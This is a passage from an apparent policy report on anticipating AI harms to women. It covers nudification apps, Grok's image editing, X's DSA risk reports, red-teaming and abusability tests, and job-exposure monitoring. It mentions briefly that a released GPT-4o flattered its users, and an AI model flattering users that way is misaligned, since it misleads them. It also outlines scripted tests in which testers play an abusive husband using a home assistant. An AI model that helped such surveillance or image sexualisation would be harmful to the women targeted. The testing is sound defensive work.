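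The complaint about vagueness is justified, and vague rules harm the people affected as well as the companies. A cautious provider may send the authority hundreds of trivial reports, while a less scrupulous one can decide that its case is not large enough to count. The cost argument is weaker for this kind of monitoring. The hypothetical provider would need each employer's monthly totals for women and men, and someone to review a sample of rejected applications. That would be a small expense for a company with 40 customers. If the rules set a numerical trigger based on those totals, the company would also know exactly when it had to report.

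## Attempts to foresee gendered risks, and how they fared

People had been warning about nudification tools since 2019, and some of the warnings were specific enough to act on. The EU's ban on such systems did not take effect until December 2026, almost a year after the Grok episode began. When the episode began, EU law already required large platforms to look for gendered risks in advance.

### Six years of warnings about undressing tools

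In June 2019 the makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, took it offline a day after the mainstream press wrote about it. They said "the probability that people will misuse it is too high", according to Nordot. Their forecast was correct, but they later sold the licence for $30,000, and others then reverse engineered the software.

In July 2019 someone launched a free bot on the messaging service Telegram that did the same thing. Within a year its users had "stripped" pictures of at least 100,000 women, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Sensity, the company that investigated the bot, sent its findings to the police, Telegram and the social network VK. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) records that neither platform had replied by the time the findings came out. Italy's data protection authority then began an investigation.

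Links advertising AI undressing apps on social media, including X and Reddit, had increased by more than 2,400% since the start of 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 24 million people visited undressing sites in September of that year (Murphy, 2023, *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*).

The most precise warning came on 14 August 2025, ten days after xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting for nudity. Fifteen consumer, privacy and children's groups asked US federal and state authorities to investigate. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), noted that Grok did not yet offer the setting for real photographs that users uploaded, but that xAI could lift this limit at any time.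 It predicted that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

Four and a half months later, Grok was making millions of sexualised images of real people. The groups had identified the step that mattered, which was letting users sexualise pictures of real people, although the letter was about nude videos and the December feature edited still photographs in public replies.

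Successful predictions are easy to find afterwards. The same letter also warned of blackmail and of Grok reproducing faces from its training data, and campaigners send regulators many letters. Judging how well such groups forecast would require counting the warnings that did not come true as well. Whatever the groups' record, xAI's staff could have tested the prediction in an afternoon by asking Grok to edit photographs of consenting colleagues, and the authorities could have asked xAI whether it had done so. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* later repeated the request to the authorities for enforcement.

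### What X's risk reports left out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to make such forecasts themselves, by looking for "systemic risks" from their design, their "related systems" and the way people use them, and it lists gender-based violence among those risks. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge, in *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, call this approach anticipatory. A risk assessment is supposed to lead platforms to change the features that make abuse easy to commit and spread, whereas removing an illegal post helps one victim after the abuse has happened.

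X (2025) came close to the right forecast in its third annual assessment, dated August 2025. It wrote that growing use of generative AI might lead people to create more material involving gender-based violence, which could then spread on X. It rated this violence as likely and severe, and so as a high risk before safeguards. It lowered the rating to medium after accounting for its safeguards, while admitting that "there is no proactive enforcement" against non-consensual nudity.

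Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok. X treated generative AI as a source of images that people might bring to the platform, although the platform had its own image generator.

Two of X's reasons for thinking the risk was manageable were also weak. It judged the reach of gender-based violence to be low to moderate, partly by counting users' reports, but a woman who doesn't know about an image can't report it. X also cited its work with StopNCII, a service that creates digital fingerprints of intimate images so that platforms can block copies. This helps when a former partner threatens to post a photograph the victim has already registered, but not when Grok has just made the image, because nobody has fingerprinted it yet.

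X's report on child sexual abuse material shows a similar gap between how X describes a risk and how it rates it. Vergnolle quotes X calling the subject a "highly adversarial area" but rating the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

A better annual report might still have missed the December feature, because the third report covered the year to 30 June 2025, before xAI had released even Grok Imagine. The Act addresses this problem by requiring platforms to carry out a separate assessment before adding any feature likely to have a critical effect on their risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X carried out and submitted such an assessment for Grok. Failing to do so would matter more than gaps in the annual report, because an assessment just before launch could have stopped the feature.

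### Did X have to assess Grok?

Whether X should have assessed Grok depends partly on the phrase "related systems", which the Digital Services Act does not define. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, thinks Grok may well be a related system. The Act gives algorithmic systems as an example, and under its preamble, platforms should consider anything that may contribute to the risks. Users can open Grok from a tab on X and post its pictures directly. xAI bought X in March 2025, and Musk announced that the two companies would combine their data, models and staff. Vergnolle goes further and concludes from a study of company law that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

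The argument against applying the Act to chatbots is that lawmakers wrote it for companies that carry other people's content, whereas a chatbot produces its own. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) argues that the Commission may therefore be able to act against X for building Grok into its platform, but not necessarily against Grok itself. The AI Act has separate rules on systemic risk for the models behind chatbots, and Yaşar notes that nobody yet knows how the two sets of rules will work together in practice.

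This argument is much stronger for the separate Grok app than for X. Grok's account posted the images publicly on X, and the Act covers risks from the way people use a platform, whatever software made the picture. Even on a narrow reading, X had to consider how such images would spread there. It is less clear whether X also had to examine and change the model that generated them, though the Commission's case may settle this.

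The Commission has begun to apply the Act to chatbots directly. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, describing it as a "hybrid service", according to Slaughter and May. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, and will then have to assess systemic risks every year and before adding critical features. It isn't clear whether a change of model, such as the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, would count as adding a critical feature. These duties still don't apply to a separate chatbot app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

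### Listing a risk without reducing it

Platforms can also assess a risk year after year and do little about it. In its December 2026 preliminary findings on scam advertisements, the European Commission said that Meta had identified the risk but that the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge cite an analysis of major pornography sites' reports, which discussed gender-based violence only in general terms and proposed equally general remedies. The Commission's cases against those sites concentrate on protecting children, and its only case specifically about gender-based violence concerns Grok.

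The Commission appears to have become more demanding. Sarah K (2026) describes two examples in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" because the company had not properly considered outside evidence. It also found that the shopping site Temu had relied on general information about online commerce instead of examining whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products.

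By that standard, X's treatment of generative AI looks inadequate, because X described an industry trend and left out its own tool. The Commission also plans guidelines on reducing the risk of gender-based violence, according to Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge. The guidelines would be most useful if they required platforms to name each generative feature they offer and give its test results.

### Testing a product by playing the abuser

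An assessment written at a desk covers only what its writers think to include. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can reveal problems they didn't think of. Large AI companies have used it for years. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025), a UNESCO playbook, adapts it for organisations without technical staff.

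The organisers first choose a single subject, such as stereotypes in job references or the harassment of women journalists. People who know the subject write scenarios with a facilitator. Participants then try the scenarios on the model while technical staff record the results for evaluators to analyse. The model's developers may help, but the playbook forbids them to control or influence the exercise.

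Chowdhury and colleagues recommend small groups of experts for narrow harms, and count people who have experienced the harm as experts. They suggest large public exercises for diffuse harms, because a pattern of slightly worse answers appears only over many conversations. They advise organisers to provide mental health support when the material is distressing.

Testers can use the scenarios to look for unintended bias with matched prompts, much like a gender-swap test. They can also look for deliberate misuse by playing someone who wants to hurt a woman. Abusability testing applies this second approach to a whole product, including features that work as designed.

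Take an invented home assistant that answers questions, keeps a family calendar and controls the heating, lights and front door. An ordinary security test imagines a stranger trying to break in. A controlling husband has no need to, because he bought the device and set up the main account. The testers might proceed as follows:

1. They choose the people and the relationship. A man manages the assistant and his wife uses it every day. In a second version the couple have separated and he has moved out, but he still has the account.
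2. They write down what he wants, which is to know where she goes, to make her feel watched and to keep her from getting help.
3. They script requests that would serve those aims. Each should look innocent alone, like asking what the family did today.
4. Two testers play the couple. They record what the assistant tells him or lets him do, whether she can see that it has happened, and whether she can stop it safely.
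5. The designers change the product, and the testers run the scripts again with the roles reversed.

Reversing the roles matters because a fix can help the wrong person. If any adult could instantly remove another from the account, a woman could lock out the husband who had left, but a husband could also lock out his wife. Similarly, notifying the wife that someone is controlling the house remotely would protect her, but notifying the husband that she has changed her privacy settings could put her in danger. A developer unaware of this problem might well send both notices for transparency.

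There is little evidence that such tests change products. In a UNESCO exercise, senior diplomats and UNESCO staff tested how generative AI might reinforce stereotypes and assist abuse of women. UNESCO's partner, Humane Intelligence, kept the model's name secret. Secrecy may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it prevents outsiders from retesting the model to see whether its developer fixed anything. DeepNude's makers withdrew their app after press coverage, not after a test. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite expert testers' unease, though it later changed its rules so that such unease could block a release.

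Like the later tests of Grok, red teaming can't show how common a harm will be in real use. It gives the developer a reason to fix the product, and perhaps a list of signs to look for after release.

### Slow effects on women's education and work

Testers cannot act out harms that would take years to appear. Chowdhury and colleagues imagine an AI tutor that treats boys as better at mathematics. It gives boys harder problems and more encouragement, girls lose confidence, and eventually fewer women enter science and engineering. Each step is plausible, but the last would take a decade or more, and by then much else would have changed. A school could measure the first step within weeks by checking whether the tutor offers equally difficult problems to girls and boys with the same marks.

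Forecasts of job losses involve a similar chain. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, and other bodies estimate how exposed women's and men's jobs are to generative AI. Exposure is roughly the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or change. It does not measure how many people will lose their jobs, because an employer might not buy the technology, might use it to produce more with the same staff, or might move workers to other tasks.

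Suppose that 30% of employed women and 15% of employed men work in highly exposed occupations. If employers eliminated one in 20 of those jobs, 1.5% of working women and 0.75% of working men would lose theirs. Women would lose jobs at twice the rate of men, but someone who read the 30% as a forecast would have overestimated women's job losses twentyfold. If employers changed the work without cutting any jobs, nobody would lose one, even though the exposure figures would be the same.

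To check the forecast later, an analyst needs employment figures split by both sex and exposure. In an invented country, over two years, employment might change like this:

| | Highly exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | -6% | -2% | 4 points |
| Men | -5% | -4% | 1 point |

Women in exposed jobs did four points worse than women in other jobs, while men in exposed jobs did only one point worse than men in other jobs. Comparing only the exposed jobs would miss this difference, because women and men in them fared about equally. The difference wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, though. A slump in construction, for example, could have cut men's employment in the other jobs and made their exposed jobs look safe by comparison. The analyst would want to see larger losses at employers that had adopted AI than at similar employers that had not.

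Long-term forecasts also need regular revision because their premises can change. Otis and colleagues forecast that future systems would serve women less well, based on a gender gap in the use of generative AI. By early 2026, that gap had closed among American users of ChatGPT.

### Turning a forecast into a monitoring plan

UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, wants the rights and experiences of women and girls taken into account at every stage of an AI system's life, according to UN Geneva (2026). In June 2026 the Unstereotype Alliance also launched a playbook to help marketers catch bias in AI-made material before they publish it. The principle is sound, but "every stage" does not tell any particular employee what to do on Monday morning. A forecast becomes useful for monitoring when someone writes down the harm, the group at risk, an early indicator, a threshold, the person responsible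 and the response. For three of the products discussed here, a plan might look like this:

| | AI tutor | Home assistant | Image editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Easier problems for girls than for boys with the same marks | One partner uses the account to watch or frighten the other | Users sexualise pictures of other people |
| Group at risk | Girls | People with a controlling partner or former partner | People in the photographs, mostly women |
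| Early indicator | Gap in the share of hard problems offered | Requests to remove a former partner's access | Share of edits that make someone else's picture more revealing |
| Threshold | Three percentage points in a week | Double the usual monthly number, or one credible report of danger | A limit set before launch |
| Person responsible | Head of the mathematics product | Head of customer safety | Safety manager on duty |
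| Response | Restore the previous version and investigate | Help the person at once, then rerun the test | Pause the editing of photographs |

The threshold has to suit the amount of data. Suppose the tutor offers a hard problem to 40% of pupils and the provider compares 5,000 girls with 5,000 boys each week, counting one problem per pupil. If the tutor treated them alike, a gap of at least three percentage points in either direction would appear by chance about once in 450 weeks. In a school with 200 girls and 200 boys, a gap that large would appear by chance in more than half of all weeks. The provider should therefore monitor for this harm, and the school should ask to see the results.

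The indicator must also give enough time to respond. Checking the tutor once a month would be enough, because a few weeks of easier problems do limited damage. The surge in Grok's images took only days, so a monthly check could have missed it entirely, and an annual risk report is too infrequent to help.

X's 2025 assessment contained parts of such a plan. It identified the harm and noted that women and marginalised groups were especially vulnerable to it. But the response it described for sudden problems began when "a high-visibility event occurs" and material was already spreading rapidly, by which point sexualised images would already have done harm.

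### Endless lists, and advice without power

A common complaint about trying to foresee risks is that the lists grow without limit, because anyone can add an item and removing one looks negligent. UN Women's *How AI is exacerbating technology-facilitated violence against women and girls* (2026) defines such violence broadly, covering any act committed, assisted, aggravated or amplified through digital tools that is likely to cause physical, sexual, psychological, social, political or economic harm. That breadth is reasonable in a definition meant to leave no victim out, but a product team using it as a checklist would never finish. A long list also produces more false alarms, as happens when a hospital monitors many groups of patients, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

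But X's report already had a section on gender-based violence, so a longer list would not have helped. X needed to connect that section to its own product. A company could do this by listing the restrictions on its products, with the harm each one prevents, and requiring a new test before anyone lifts a restriction. The list of restrictions is finite because it contains only limits the company has set. The rule against using the "Spicy" setting on real photographs would have been near the top of xAI's list. This method would miss harms that no existing restriction addresses, so the company would still need red teaming and user reports to find them.

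It is harder to answer the objection that the people consulted rarely have the power to stop a release. The UNESCO playbook observes that those most affected by a technology are often best placed to identify its harms, but under its approach they still depend on senior leaders' support. Even professional auditors have limited influence. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to have independent audits, and the consultancy FTI criticised X on matters the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts that X then hired a different auditor, BDO. Companies may have other reasons to change auditors, but an auditor who can lose the contract after a critical report is less independent than the law was meant to ensure.

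Outside groups with a veto over every release could hold up a safety fix as easily as a dangerous feature. They may also disagree with one another, and they answer to their members or funders, not to the product's users. A limited power to delay would be easier to defend. A panel that included experts on abuse could require a two-week pause and a specified test before a company lifted a restriction, with an exception for urgent fixes. The company could still go ahead, but only after giving written reasons. In the case of one-click photo editing, X would have lost two weeks of traffic. The delay would achieve little if the company could ignore the test results, so the results and the written reasons should go to an authority that can fine it. In the EU, both could be included in the assessment that platforms must already send the Commission before launching a critical feature.
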